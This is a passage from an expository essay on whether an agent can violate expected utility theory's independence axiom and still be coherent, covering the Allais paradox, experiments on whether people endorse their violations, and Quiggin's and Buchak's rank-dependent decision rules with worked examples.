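# Can an agent be coherent without maximising expected utility? Violations of the independence axiom and their defence

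## What does the independence axiom demand?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will bring about. The prevailing answer is expected utility theory, which says that a rational agent has a utility function that gives each outcome a number according to how good the agent considers it. The agent scores a risky option by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products, and it prefers the option with the higher score. Historians usually trace the idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who used it in 1738 to explain why nobody will pay a fortune for a gamble whose average payoff is infinite. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form by deriving the rule from a few conditions on preferences. An agent that meets these conditions ranks options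 as if by expected utility, even if it never calculates anything.

The independence axiom is the most contested of these conditions. Roughly, it requires an agent who prefers A to B to also prefer a gamble between A and some third option C to a gamble between B and C with the same odds. In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais presented a pair of choice problems in which many people's answers violate the axiom, and theorists have since developed decision rules that deliberately violate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists aversion to risk among four major challenges to expected utility theory, along with infinite value, incommensurable goods and imprecise probabilities. Whether an agent can violate independence and still be coherent depends on exactly what the axiom requires and on what "coherent" means.

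### Prospects and the four axioms

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, a defence of expected utility theory, takes a final outcome to be a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. A prospect, or lottery, is a probability distribution over final outcomes. For example, $1M for certain is a prospect, and so is a 10% chance of $5M with $0 otherwise. A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, A ~ B means that it is indifferent between them, and A ≽ B means that it either prefers A or is indifferent. Prospects can also be prizes in a mixture, written pA + (1 − p)C, which gives the agent prospect A with probability p and prospect C otherwise.

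In this notation the standard axioms are as follows.

- Completeness: for any two prospects, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can compare everything.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. No prospect is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it fails to be outweighed.
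- Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p above 0.

Some textbooks state independence for indifference (if A ~ B, then swapping A for B inside a mixture makes no difference), some for ≽, and some for strict preference, as above. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, note that these versions are equivalent given suitable ordering and continuity conditions. *Money-Pump Arguments* points out that a weaker version, on which mixing may turn a preference into indifference but never reverse it, does not yield expected utility even with the other three axioms.

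Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the independence axiom explicitly. According to Fishburn and Wakker, they applied the operation of mixing to whole classes of equally good prospects instead of to single prospects. They thereby implicitly assumed the indifference version of the axiom, which says that replacing one prospect in a mixture with an equally good one leaves the mixture equally good. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements of the axiom in 1950, and in 1952 Edmond Malinvaud showed where the original theory had assumed it.

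### Why independence makes preferences linear in probability

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, with b the best and w the worst. Continuity and independence together guarantee that for each outcome x there is exactly one probability, call it u(x), at which the agent is indifferent between x for certain and the mixture u(x)b + (1 − u(x))w. Now take any prospect that gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Replace x₁ by its equivalent mixture of b and w. By independence the agent is indifferent to the replacement, whatever the rest of the prospect contains. Do the same for x₂, and so on to the end. Only b and w are left, and the total probability of b is

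p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Since the agent prefers a higher chance of b to a lower one, it ranks all prospects by this sum, which is expected utility. The zero and unit of u are arbitrary, as they are for a temperature scale.

Suppose an agent is indifferent between $1M for certain and an even chance of $5M or $0. We can then set its utilities at 0 for $0, 1 for $1M and 2 for $5M. A prospect with a 50% chance of $1M, a 10% chance of $5M and a 40% chance of $0 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. Replacing the $1M with the equivalent gamble raises the chance of $5M from 10% to 35%, and the expected utility is still 0.35 × 2 = 0.7.

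Linearity has a simple geometrical meaning when there are three outcomes. Each prospect is a point in a triangle, with the probability of the worst outcome on one axis and that of the best on the other. HET Website's *The Early Debates* uses this diagram, which is Marschak's, to show that under independence the lines joining equally good prospects are straight and parallel. Their slope is the utility gap between the middle and worst outcomes divided by the gap between the best and middle ones, so it does not depend on the probabilities. For the agent just described, the slope is 1. It will accept one more percentage point of probability of $0 in return for one more point of $5M, both taken from $1M, whatever prospect it starts with. For an agent that violates independence, this exchange rate changes with the rest of the prospect.

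Without independence, the other three axioms, with continuity in a somewhat stronger form, still guarantee a function V such that A ≽ B exactly when V(A) ≥ V(B). The agent still has a complete, transitive ranking and can maximise V, but V need not be an expected utility. Fishburn (1988) develops rankings of this kind in *Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory*, along with others that drop transitivity as well as independence.

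A formula can look non-linear without violating independence. *The Early Debates* gives the example of squaring expected utility (where it is positive), which changes the numbers but not the ranking. A scoring rule violates independence only if no rescaling of its scores turns it into an expectation.

To add up the chances of b, the agent must also treat an even chance of an even chance of $5M as a 25% chance of $5M. Decision theorists call this the reduction of compound lotteries. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, observes that the usual mathematics assumes this principle without stating it, because a mixture of two probability distributions is itself a distribution, so the intuitive difference between one draw and two disappears. An agent that enjoys suspense, or distrusts games with several stages, may reject the principle, so some choices that seem to violate independence may instead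 violate reduction. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests that the whole dispute over independence could be recast as one about transitivity and a related principle, that preferences between uncertain acts depend only on their probability distributions over outcomes.

### Disliking risk without breaking the axiom

An agent can avoid risk and still satisfy the independence axiom. Economists model risk aversion with a concave utility function, on which each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. Suppose an agent maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth. It has $100 and can stake everything on a fair coin toss that will either double its wealth or halve it. The average result is $125, but the agent is indifferent between tossing the coin and keeping its $100, since log 200 and log 50 average out at log 100. It would therefore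 rather have $110 for certain than toss the coin. Now suppose that, whichever of those two options it chooses, there is an even chance that it will end up with $400 instead. Both expected logarithms change, but the gap between them halves, from log 1.1 to half of log 1.1, and no mixing of this sort can reverse the preference.

Compare an agent that scores each prospect by its mean payoff minus its standard deviation, which measures how widely the payoffs spread around the mean. (Any multiple of the standard deviation would do for the illustration; here the multiple is 1.)

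| Prospect | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $50 for certain | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| B: $100 with probability 0.8, otherwise $0 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Even chance of A or $100 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| Even chance of B or $100 | 90 | 30 | 60 |

The agent prefers A to B, but when each is mixed with the same even chance of $100, it prefers the mixture containing B. Adding the $100 introduces spread to A, which had none, and reduces the spread of B. No utility function for money can account for both preferences, because the $100 would add the same amount to the expected utility of each mixture and cancel out in the comparison.

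This rule has a worse defect. An agent who follows it would turn down a free ticket with a 10% chance of $100. The ticket's mean is $10 and its standard deviation is $30, so it scores −20, while having nothing scores 0. Yet the ticket can't leave the agent worse off and might leave it better off. One prospect stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a probability of something at least that good, and a higher probability for some outcome. The ticket dominates a certain $0 in this sense. Every expected utility maximiser respects stochastic dominance, but an agent can respect it without satisfying independence, and most of the serious rivals to expected utility theory do respect it. The defect is therefore not a reason to reject all violations of independence. *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on similar dominance conditions in its case against violators,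 and argues that even a risk-averse agent should accept them because the dominated prospect is at least as likely to end badly.

Behaviour alone is often not enough to distinguish the two agents. Stefánsson notes that an agent may decline a favourable bet because each extra unit of money is worth less to them, or because of an attitude to risks and chances that has nothing to do with quantities of money. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz finds it strange that economics should treat the two as one thing. An agent might value every penny equally and still avoid gambles, or find extra money less and less useful and still love the thrill of gambling. Such agents threaten expected utility theory only if their dislike or love of gambles attaches to the prospect as a whole and not to some outcome that a fuller description would include.

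### Samuelson's argument and its critics

One reason to accept independence is that an agent never receives the outcomes of two branches of a lottery together. A similar condition fails for goods that an agent can have together. Whether someone prefers a left shoe to a glove may depend on whether they also have the right shoe, because a right shoe makes a left one more valuable. Economists call the two shoes complements. If A lies on one branch of a lottery and C on the other, C cannot improve A in this way, because an agent who gets A does not get C.

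*The Early Debates* uses an example to guard against a common misreading of the axiom. Someone prefers a free trip to Paris to a free trip to London. Two travel agencies offer these trips as prizes, and each then introduces a 20% chance of receiving a book of vouchers for London theatres instead of the trip. This change gives the person no reason to switch to London, because although the vouchers would go well with a trip there, they replace the trip.

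The American economist Paul Samuelson came to this argument slowly, having begun as a severe critic of expected utility theory, as Moscati (2016) recounts in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a short note based on Moscati's history, credits his conversion to a sentence in a 1950 letter from the statistician Leonard Savage, which said that no sane person would prefer an action whose consequence is never better than the alternative's and sometimes worse. In Fishburn and Wakker's slightly different account, Savage first won Samuelson over with a betting argument, and Samuelson then found a reason he liked better: Samuelson (1952), in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom*, reports "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'".

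Savage's sentence seems impossible to deny, but whether it implies independence depends on what counts as a consequence. If a consequence can itself be a prospect, then an even chance of A or C is better than an even chance of B or C whenever A is preferred to B, and independence follows. If consequences are only final outcomes, independence does not follow. For example, A may be $50 for certain and B a gamble that usually pays $100. Neither is then better in every case, so the sentence does not apply. *Money-Pump Arguments* acknowledges a related worry that its own dominance principle for events may already assume part of what an argument for independence has to prove.

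Samuelson regarded his axiom as a version of Savage's sure-thing principle, according to which the choice between two options should not depend on states of the world where they give the same result. Savage's example was a businessman who would buy a property whether the Republicans or the Democrats won the next election, and who should therefore buy it without waiting. Fishburn and Wakker show that the two conditions are equivalent only if the agent cares about nothing but the probabilities of its outcomes and the states are rich enough to generate every lottery. Without the first assumption, an agent can satisfy the sure-thing principle while having a separate value function for each state, for example by valuing money more in wet weather.

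A critic can grant that only one branch happens and still reject the conclusion. Suppose the agencies' substitute prize is a film about Paris. Someone who has just missed the trip may watch it with bitter disappointment, though they would have enjoyed it well enough if Paris had never been on offer. The value of the film then depends partly on what else might have happened. Defenders can reply that a disappointing film is a different outcome from a pleasant one. A deeper objection, which does not rely on feelings, is that an agent may care about how spread out its possible results are, or how likely disaster is, and these are features of the whole prospect rather than of any single branch. The critic therefore denies that the value of a prospect must be built up branch by branch. Samuelson's argument removes the most familiar reason for evaluating things jointly, but it does not show that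 there are no others. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* finds nothing incoherent in a desire for predictability, and Buchak, a philosopher who defends a rival to expected utility theory, asks whether agents that violate the theory may still be taking the means to their ends in a rationally permissible way.

### Three senses of "coherent"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the subject as concerned with how an agent's attitudes "cohere together". The phrase can mean at least three things, and the agent who uses the mean-and-deviation rule shows why we should distinguish them.

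Coherence can mean having a consistent ranking at one time. An agent that violates independence can still be coherent in this sense, because if it ranks prospects by giving each a single number, its preferences are complete and transitive. Adding independence to the definition of a consistent ranking would make violators incoherent merely by stipulation.

Coherence can also mean that an agent's later choices match its plans, which economists call dynamic consistency. Suppose an agent gets $100 if a fair coin lands heads and a choice between A and B if it lands tails. Before the toss, the plan to take B scores 60 and the plan to take A scores 50, so the agent plans to take B. After the coin lands tails, A scores 50 and B scores 40, so the agent takes A, even though it foresaw this outcome of the toss and its scoring rule has not changed. *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and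 uncertainty* examines how far independence follows from dynamic consistency combined with separability, on which a choice should depend only on what can still be reached, and the reduction of sequential choices to single ones. An agent that still counts the lost $100 after the coin lands could therefore carry out its plan and take B, but it would violate separability.

Finally, "coherent" may mean that an agent never pays for what it could have kept for free. A money pump is a decision problem that makes an agent do this even though the agent knows the whole problem in advance. An agent that changes its mind after the coin lands has not yet paid for anything, and if it expects to change its mind, it can take this into account before the toss.

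## Why do the Allais choices break the axiom, and do people stand by them?

Allais's example consists of two choices, each between two lotteries. He used sums of 100 and 500 million French francs. In the usual dollar version, the lotteries are:

- L1: $1M for certain.
- L2: a 10% chance of $5M, an 89% chance of $1M and a 1% chance of $0.
- L3: an 11% chance of $1M, otherwise $0.
- L4: a 10% chance of $5M, otherwise $0.

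Many people prefer L1 to L2 because a certain million is already a fortune, and they do not want to take even a 1% risk of losing it for a larger one. Many of them also prefer L4 to L3. In that pair they will probably get nothing whichever lottery they pick, and a 10% chance feels much like an 11% chance, so they choose the bigger prize. An expected utility maximiser cannot have both preferences, though each makes sense by itself.

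### The contradiction

Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of $0, $1M and $5M. If an expected utility maximiser prefers L1 to L2, then

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

If the same agent prefers L4 to L3, then

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1),

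which is the reverse of what the first preference requires.

The derivation holds whatever the utilities are, so the diminishing value of money cannot make the pair of choices consistent with expected utility. If $0, $1M and $5M have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, an agent should choose L2 (1.09 against 1) and L4 (0.20 against 0.11). If the utility of $5M is only 1.05, it should choose L1 and L3. The preferred option changes in both problems when the utility of $5M passes 1.1. An agent can therefore take the certain million because further millions add little, but it must then also take the 11% chance of $1M over the 10% chance of $5M.

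Savage made the role of independence easier to see by imagining a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| L3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever lottery the agent chooses. On the other eleven tickets, L1 and L3 pay $1M, while L2 and L4 give a gamble, G, with a 10/11 chance of $5M and a 1/11 chance of $0. So L1 gives an 11% chance of $1M and L2 an 11% chance of G, each combined with an 89% chance of $1M. L3 and L4 give the same 11% chances, each combined with an 89% chance of $0. Under the independence axiom, the 89% part that a pair shares should not affect the choice within that pair, so anyone who prefers $1M to G should choose L1 and L3, and anyone who prefers G should choose L2 and L4.

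This argument relies on the reduction of compound lotteries, since it treats L4 as the same thing as an 11% chance of playing G. It also splits the certain million of L1 into an 11% chance and an 89% chance of the same sum, a step Mongin suspects is also questionable. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum and his collaborators question this step on experimental grounds. Most theorists still take the Allais choices to violate independence and not reduction. Mongin thinks their most influential reason may be that rival theories are easier to develop mathematically if they keep reduction. That is a good reason for a modeller, but it is not evidence of how people who choose L1 and L4 think.

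Allais also devised another, less famous kind of counterexample, now called the common-ratio effect. Suppose someone prefers $1M for certain to an 80% chance of $5M, but prefers a 4% chance of $5M to a 5% chance of $1M. Each option in the second pair is equivalent to a 5% chance of getting the matching option in the first pair and $0 otherwise. Independence, with $0 as the third option C, therefore directly forbids the reversal. In general, the effect occurs when someone prefers a probability p of a smaller prize to a lower probability q of a larger one, but reverses the preference when both probabilities shrink by the same factor. Experimenters find this reversal clearly more often than the original Allais pattern. But they usually set p at 1, which makes the smaller prize certain in the first pair and probably raises the number of violations.

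### What Allais wanted to prove

Allais did not intend his example as a report on human behaviour. Mongin read the proceedings of the May 1952 Paris conference on risk, where Allais and a few French colleagues argued with a largely American group that included Savage, Samuelson and Marschak. He found that hardly anyone there believed expected utility theory described real behaviour. Samuelson called the theory "rather insignificant" as an account of how people act, and defended only its normative interest. Savage granted that behaviour would only sometimes agree with his axioms, but presented them as principles that "nobody would like deliberately to contravene". Only Milton Friedman tried at any length to discuss the theory as an empirical generalisation, and he drew little response. This audience would have learned nothing new from an experiment in which ordinary people violated the theory.

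The conference proceedings do not contain the famous example. Allais seems to have tried it on Savage in a conversation outside the sessions, and Savage's answers violated his own theory. Two French colleagues, Massé and Morlat, had already presented similar paired choices at the conference. Allais wrote up his example that summer and published it in 1953.

Allais wrote that since everyone agreed that real people do not maximise expected utility, the only open question was whether a rational person should. Pointing to a set of axioms does not answer this, because one can also ask whether a rational person should obey the axioms. He proposed a shorter list of his own: a rational person has an ordering of the options, uses objective probabilities where they exist and respects stochastic dominance. Expected utility does not follow from these conditions. His opponents could reply that a short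 list begs the question as much as a long one, and Mongin conjectures that this is why Allais then offered what he called an "experimental definition of rationality". This meant observing the choices of people whom everyone considers rational, who understand probability and think before they choose. Allais claimed that very prudent people of this kind choose L1 and L4.

Allais offered two reasons for the choices. One was the security of a certain gain, which matters in the first pair but is not available in the second. The other contradicts Samuelson's argument that prizes on different branches of a lottery cannot complement each other. Allais thought the chances themselves can be complements, so that an 11% chance of winning $1M does not mean the same thing when the other 89% also brings $1M as when it brings nothing. Mongin doubts that people reason this way while choosing, because it requires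 comparing the two problems, but a reflective person might do so when explaining the choices afterwards. He also points out that neither reason shows that a rational person must make these choices. If rationality means consistent choice, giving great weight to certainty is like having a steeply curved utility function, which is compatible with consistency but not required by it.

Mongin therefore distinguishes two conclusions that Allais might have drawn. The weaker is that a rational person may sometimes depart from expected utility. The stronger is that for some rational people, such as the very prudent, following the theory would be irrational. Allais was clearly tempted by the stronger conclusion, but the weaker one was enough to answer Samuelson, who had claimed that the axioms follow from the notion of rationality under risk.

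### How the example became evidence about behaviour

Later in 1952 Allais sent a questionnaire to correspondents he had picked and gave a shorter version to his seminar in Paris. He selected 101 responses for analysis but published no results until 1979, when he reported that 46% had violated expected utility in the famous example. The poll was a weak test of what rational people do because Allais simply assumed that the decision theorists and engineering students he approached were rational. Critics mocked the idea that passing difficult exams could show that someone was rational.

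Mongin dates the purely behavioural reading to a 1979 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In their version, people chose between 2,400 in Israeli currency for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also chose between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. In the first problem 82% chose the certain sum, in the second 83% chose the lottery with the larger prize, and 61% did both. Most earlier experiments had found violations in 27% to 42% of subjects.

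Almost all the violations are choices of L1 and L4, although choosing L2 and L3 violates the theory just as much. If the violations were slips that people made equally often in both problems, the two patterns would be about equally common, so the violations must have a systematic cause. Decision rules that weigh probabilities non-linearly can reproduce the pattern. The attraction of certainty doesn't fully explain it, because MacCrimmon and Larsson (1979) still found violations after replacing the sure prize with suitable uncertain ones. The pattern may not match what people would want on reflection, however, because mistakes can also be systematic.

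### Do violators want to change their answers?

Before 1979, a few experimenters tested whether people stand by their Allais choices. According to Mongin, MacCrimmon's 1968 study was the first and influenced the others. Its subjects, 38 business people, made their choices and then read two written answers, supposedly from earlier participants. One defended choices that satisfy the axiom, and the other defended the Allais choices by appealing to certainty. The subjects wrote down which answer they accepted and why, repeated the process twice with small variations, and then discussed their choices with MacCrimmon in person. In these interviews they moved towards the axiom. Mongin objects that MacCrimmon did not report how many subjects' final choices matched the reasons they gave. Interviews are also a doubtful way to test this, because a subject may take the experimenter's explanation of a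 principle as an argument for it.

Slovic and Tversky (1974) therefore used written arguments instead of an interview. Their 29 subjects chose, read an argument against their choices and then chose again. Those who had followed expected utility read a defence of the Allais choices, and those who had made the Allais choices read a defence of expected utility in the manner of Savage. At the end, 17 of the 29 made the Allais choices. Another 39 people rated both arguments before choosing. Their ratings tended to favour Allais's argument, but their choices clearly conformed to expected utility. Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile the two results, so they drew no overall conclusion. Moskowitz (1974) let his subjects discuss the arguments with one another. They moved towards expected utility, though a significant proportion kept to the Allais choices.

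MacCrimmon and Larsson had only 19 subjects but gave them many more problems, and asked them to rate general rules of choice from 0 to 10. On average, the subjects rated a rule that favoured certainty above the rules of expected utility theory. In the common-ratio problems, 12 of the 19 clearly violated the theory, and these 12 also gave the certainty rule notably higher marks, so their principles fitted their choices. But in the Allais-type problems, ten subjects chose entirely in line with expected utility while rating its rules below the one that favoured certainty. It is hard to identify people's considered view when they follow a theory but prefer a rule that contradicts it.

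None of these early studies had more than about 50 subjects. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and paid them according to their decisions. They drew on the example of Savage, who changed his second choice after thinking about Allais's example and said he had corrected an error. Participants first saw general rules, in which coloured circles stood for unspecified lotteries, and decided for each rule whether to have it applied to their choices or to choose for themselves. Six of the rules were axioms, including independence, and six were the opposites of these axioms. The participants then chose between actual lotteries picked to provoke violations. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and a choice they had made, and could change the choice, drop the rule or keep both.

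Independence was adopted by 83% of participants and its opposite by 14%, but 75% of those who adopted independence went on to violate it. Across all six axioms, participants resolved 47% of the conflicts by changing their lottery choices to fit the axiom and 13% by giving up the axiom, and they left 37% unresolved. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the choices that participants changed as mistakes by the participants' own standards.

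These last figures pool independence with axioms such as transitivity and stochastic dominance, which are much harder to reject. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine separated the axioms in the same data. They found that people treated violations as mistakes only for transitivity and for the requirement that removing an unchosen option should not change one's choice. They found no such evidence for independence. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more demanding axioms even when someone points them out. The popularity of independence as an abstract rule therefore does not show how people who violate it regard their own violations.

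Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design had made the axioms look more appealing than they were. It presented each axiom alongside its opposite, which makes almost any sensible rule look attractive, and it allowed revisions only to people who had adopted an axiom and then broken it. Herweg and colleagues removed the opposites, called the axioms "choice assistants", displayed the lotteries so that participants could see what they might regret, and let everybody reconsider all their choices. They tested branch independence rather than the full independence axiom. Branch independence says that a result two lotteries share should not affect the choice between them, whatever that result is. The Allais choices violate this condition, since the two problems differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay.

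The main analysis covers 237 people at the University of Bonn. Only 40% wanted their choices made according to branch independence, and 40% violated it. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. Of the violations that fitted either description, about 70% were intentional across the four axioms tested, and about 91% were for branch independence alone. The figure was similar for another 112 people, who saw the lotteries in the plainer format of the earlier experiment.

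The headline result that 52% of people intentionally violate at least one axiom covers only the 45% or so whose behaviour was clear enough to classify, so it amounts to less than a quarter of all participants. These intentional violators also include people who rejected an axiom at the outset, broke it and then changed nothing, whether from conviction or because they had stopped paying attention. When Herweg and colleagues looked only at people who had initially endorsed branch independence, the share of intentional violations fell to 62.5%, and they could no longer rule out an even split between intention and mistake. Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck is therefore about whether to count people who never wanted the axiom. If the question is whether violators stand by their choices, leaving these people out seems wrong. Herweg and colleagues also cite two recent studies by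 Humphrey and Kruse, who showed people arguments about their particular choices instead of abstract rules and found that many stood by their violations.

People can also reconsider their choices without being told about any axiom. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) had 308 people in Britain and Germany make the same 15 decisions five times, with no feedback. The proportion whose choices in a round fitted expected utility theory perfectly rose from 24% in the first round to 40% in the last. Violations of independence fell only from 32% to 25%, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.060), and most of the improvement came from fewer violations of other axioms. To test independence, participants chose between two gambles with the same average payoff of 12 euros or pounds, and then between the same two gambles with every chance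 of winning halved. Unlike in Allais's problem, no option was certain and neither had a higher average payoff than the other. Repetition seems to remove some careless inconsistency, but we can learn little from these results about someone who wants the security of L1.

### What a change of mind can show

When people revise choices that violate the axiom, we usually cannot tell whether they have seen a mistake or given in to an argument. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's shorter online experiment on independence, people with lower scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which rewards resisting a tempting wrong answer, were more likely to bring their choices into line with the axiom. This would be surprising if revision came mainly from careful thought, though Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the finding as only suggestive. Dohmen and Gerasimou found that people who became more consistent without any prompting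 had higher cognitive ability than those who did not. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but together they suggest that working something out for oneself and deferring to a rule may be different processes.

People may also adopt independence because they like general rules. Someone who adopts it before seeing any lotteries may think it is right in nearly every case and not worth giving up for a few dollars. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that participants might adopt a rule because they find making decisions effortful. Rejecting the opposite rule does not show that someone accepts independence without exception, because a person who wants to follow the axiom only sometimes would adopt neither. Outright confusion is a less likely explanation for the axiom's popularity, since Nielsen and Rehbeck found that participants who understood the experiment better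 were more likely to adopt independence and less likely to adopt its opposite. The stakes also matter, because the largest prize was $30, and a certain $30 does not offer the kind of security that led Allais's prudent person to choose L1.

Refusal to revise is no easier to interpret. People may refuse out of conviction, but also because they are tired or embarrassed, or, as Bayle and colleagues suggest, because they don't see the conflict. Mongin would therefore have people choose, rate general rules and then choose again in new problems. He would count as rational only those whose final choices agree with the rules they endorse. He reports one similar test, in a doctoral thesis by Eli (2017). Among the people who passed, more endorsed a rule that favours certainty than endorsed one from expected utility theory. Mongin adds that this result needs checking with a wider set of rules.

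Some violations disappear with practice, and some people disown theirs, so a defender of expected utility can infer that a violation does not by itself reveal a considered preference. It does not follow that independence is a requirement of rationality. Even if everyone revised their choices to satisfy the axiom, that would show only that they found it persuasive.

Savage told the Paris conference that nobody would deliberately violate his principles, so a critic needs only a few people who understand independence, reject it and choose accordingly to refute him. MacCrimmon and Larsson believed that they had found "many careful, intelligent decision makers" who did this, and the Bonn experiment also suggests that such people exist. Their existence does not show that they are rational. Many gamblers still believe, after patient explanation, that a run of red makes black more likely on the next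 spin of a fair roulette wheel. We call this a fallacy, however many gamblers stand by it, because we can show what is wrong with it.

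## Which decision rules weigh outcomes non-linearly?

To show that someone has reasoned badly, we need some account of how they reasoned. For the Allais choices, this requires a rule that a careful agent could follow and that leads to L1 and L4. Economists have proposed many such rules, and Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, put the number of alternatives to expected utility theory well into double figures. The theories he calls conventional keep completeness, transitivity, continuity and stochastic dominance, and give up only independence.

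### Weighting probabilities without violating dominance

Suppose we want the last 1% of probability, the step from near-certainty to certainty, to count for more than other steps of the same size. The simplest way is to replace each probability in the expected utility formula with a weight. Number the outcomes of a prospect from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let r be an increasing function with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. The score is then

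r(p₁)u(x₁) + r(p₂)u(x₂) + … + r(pₙ)u(xₙ).

This rule has absurd consequences. Let r(p) = p², and compare $1M for certain with an even chance of $1M or $1M plus one dollar. The certain million has a weight of 1. Each outcome of the gamble has a weight of 0.5² = 0.25, so the gamble scores about half as much, although it can't turn out worse. With r(p) = √p, the weights add up to more than 1, and the agent would give up a certain million for an even chance of $1M or one dollar less. Starmer credits Fishburn (1978) with noticing that such a rule always respects stochastic dominance only if r(p) = p, which turns it back into expected utility. Most theorists have considered this objection fatal.

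The economist John Quiggin found a way round the problem in 1982. He applied r to the probability of getting at least a given outcome, instead of to the probability of that outcome alone. The weight of xᵢ becomes

r(pᵢ + … + pₙ) − r(pᵢ₊₁ + … + pₙ),

which is r of the chance of doing at least as well as xᵢ, minus r of the chance of doing better. For the best outcome, the weight is simply r(pₙ). Economists call such rules rank-dependent, because an outcome's weight depends on its place in the ranking as well as on its probability. When we add up the weights, everything cancels except r(1), so the total is always 1. In the example with r(p) = p², the result with the extra dollar now has a weight of 0.25 and the plain million a weight of 0.75. The gamble scores slightly more than the certain million, as it should.

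Starmer finds one feature of the model less appealing. A tiny change in an outcome can alter its weight dramatically if it moves the outcome past another in the ranking, while a huge change that leaves the ranking alone doesn't affect the weight. The score still doesn't jump, because outcomes are almost equally good when they swap places.

### The example agent

Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, arranges the same sum as a series of gains:

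u(x₁) + r(chance of at least x₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(chance of xₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

To calculate a prospect's risk-weighted expected utility, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which is the least it can get. It then adds each further gain in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much. The rule respects stochastic dominance because r is increasing. A dominating prospect offers at least as high a chance of every gain and a higher chance of some gain, so its score must be higher.

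Suppose an agent has r(p) = p² and utilities of 0 for $0, 1 for $1M and 2 for $5M. To score L2, it starts at 0, because it may get nothing. It has a 99% chance of at least $1M, which adds 0.99² × 1 = 0.9801. It has a 10% chance of the further gain from $1M to $5M, which adds 0.1² × 1 = 0.01, for a total of 0.9901. The table gives its scores for all four Allais lotteries and for the gamble G, which L2 and L4 offer on the first eleven tickets.

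| Prospect | Expected utility | Example agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| L1: $1M for certain | 1 | 1 |
| L2: 10% $5M, 89% $1M, 1% $0 | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| L3: 11% $1M, otherwise $0 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| L4: 10% $5M, otherwise $0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| G: 10/11 chance of $5M, otherwise $0 | 1.82 | 1.65 |

The agent chooses L1 and L4. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose L2 and L4, so the weighting changes only the first choice. To turn L1 into L2, we first take the million off ticket 1, which lowers the chance of winning something from 100% to 99% and the gamble's value by 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199. We then raise the prize on tickets 2 to 11 from $1M to $5M, which adds only 0.01. When we turn L3 into L4, the higher prize again adds 0.01, but taking the million off ticket 1 lowers the chance of winning from 11% to 10% and the value by only 0.0121 − 0.01 = 0.0021. The agent gives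 a percentage point of probability more weight the closer it brings a gain to certainty.

With r(p) = p² and the utility of $1M set at 1, the agent makes the Allais choices for any utility of $5M between 1.21 and 2.99. More generally, Buchak shows that r permits both choices only if r(0.11) − r(0.10) is smaller than 1 − r(0.99).

The agent prefers G (score 1.65) to $1M for certain (score 1), so independence requires it to choose L2 and L4. It chooses L4, but it violates independence by choosing L1 in the first pair.

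When r(p) = p², the agent's score for a prospect is the expected utility of the worse of two independent draws from it, because the probability that both draws give at least x is the square of the probability that a single draw does. For L2, the worse draw is $5M with probability 0.01, $1M with probability 0.9701 and $0 with probability 0.0199, which gives 0.9901 again. The agent ranks prospects as an expected utility maximiser would if it always received the worse of two draws, though the agent doesn't believe there will be two draws.

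When we draw twice from a mixture of A and C, one draw may come from A and the other from C, and the score then depends on which is lower. Changing C can therefore alter how much an improvement in A is worth, even though the agent will never receive both.

### Which axiom takes the place of independence?

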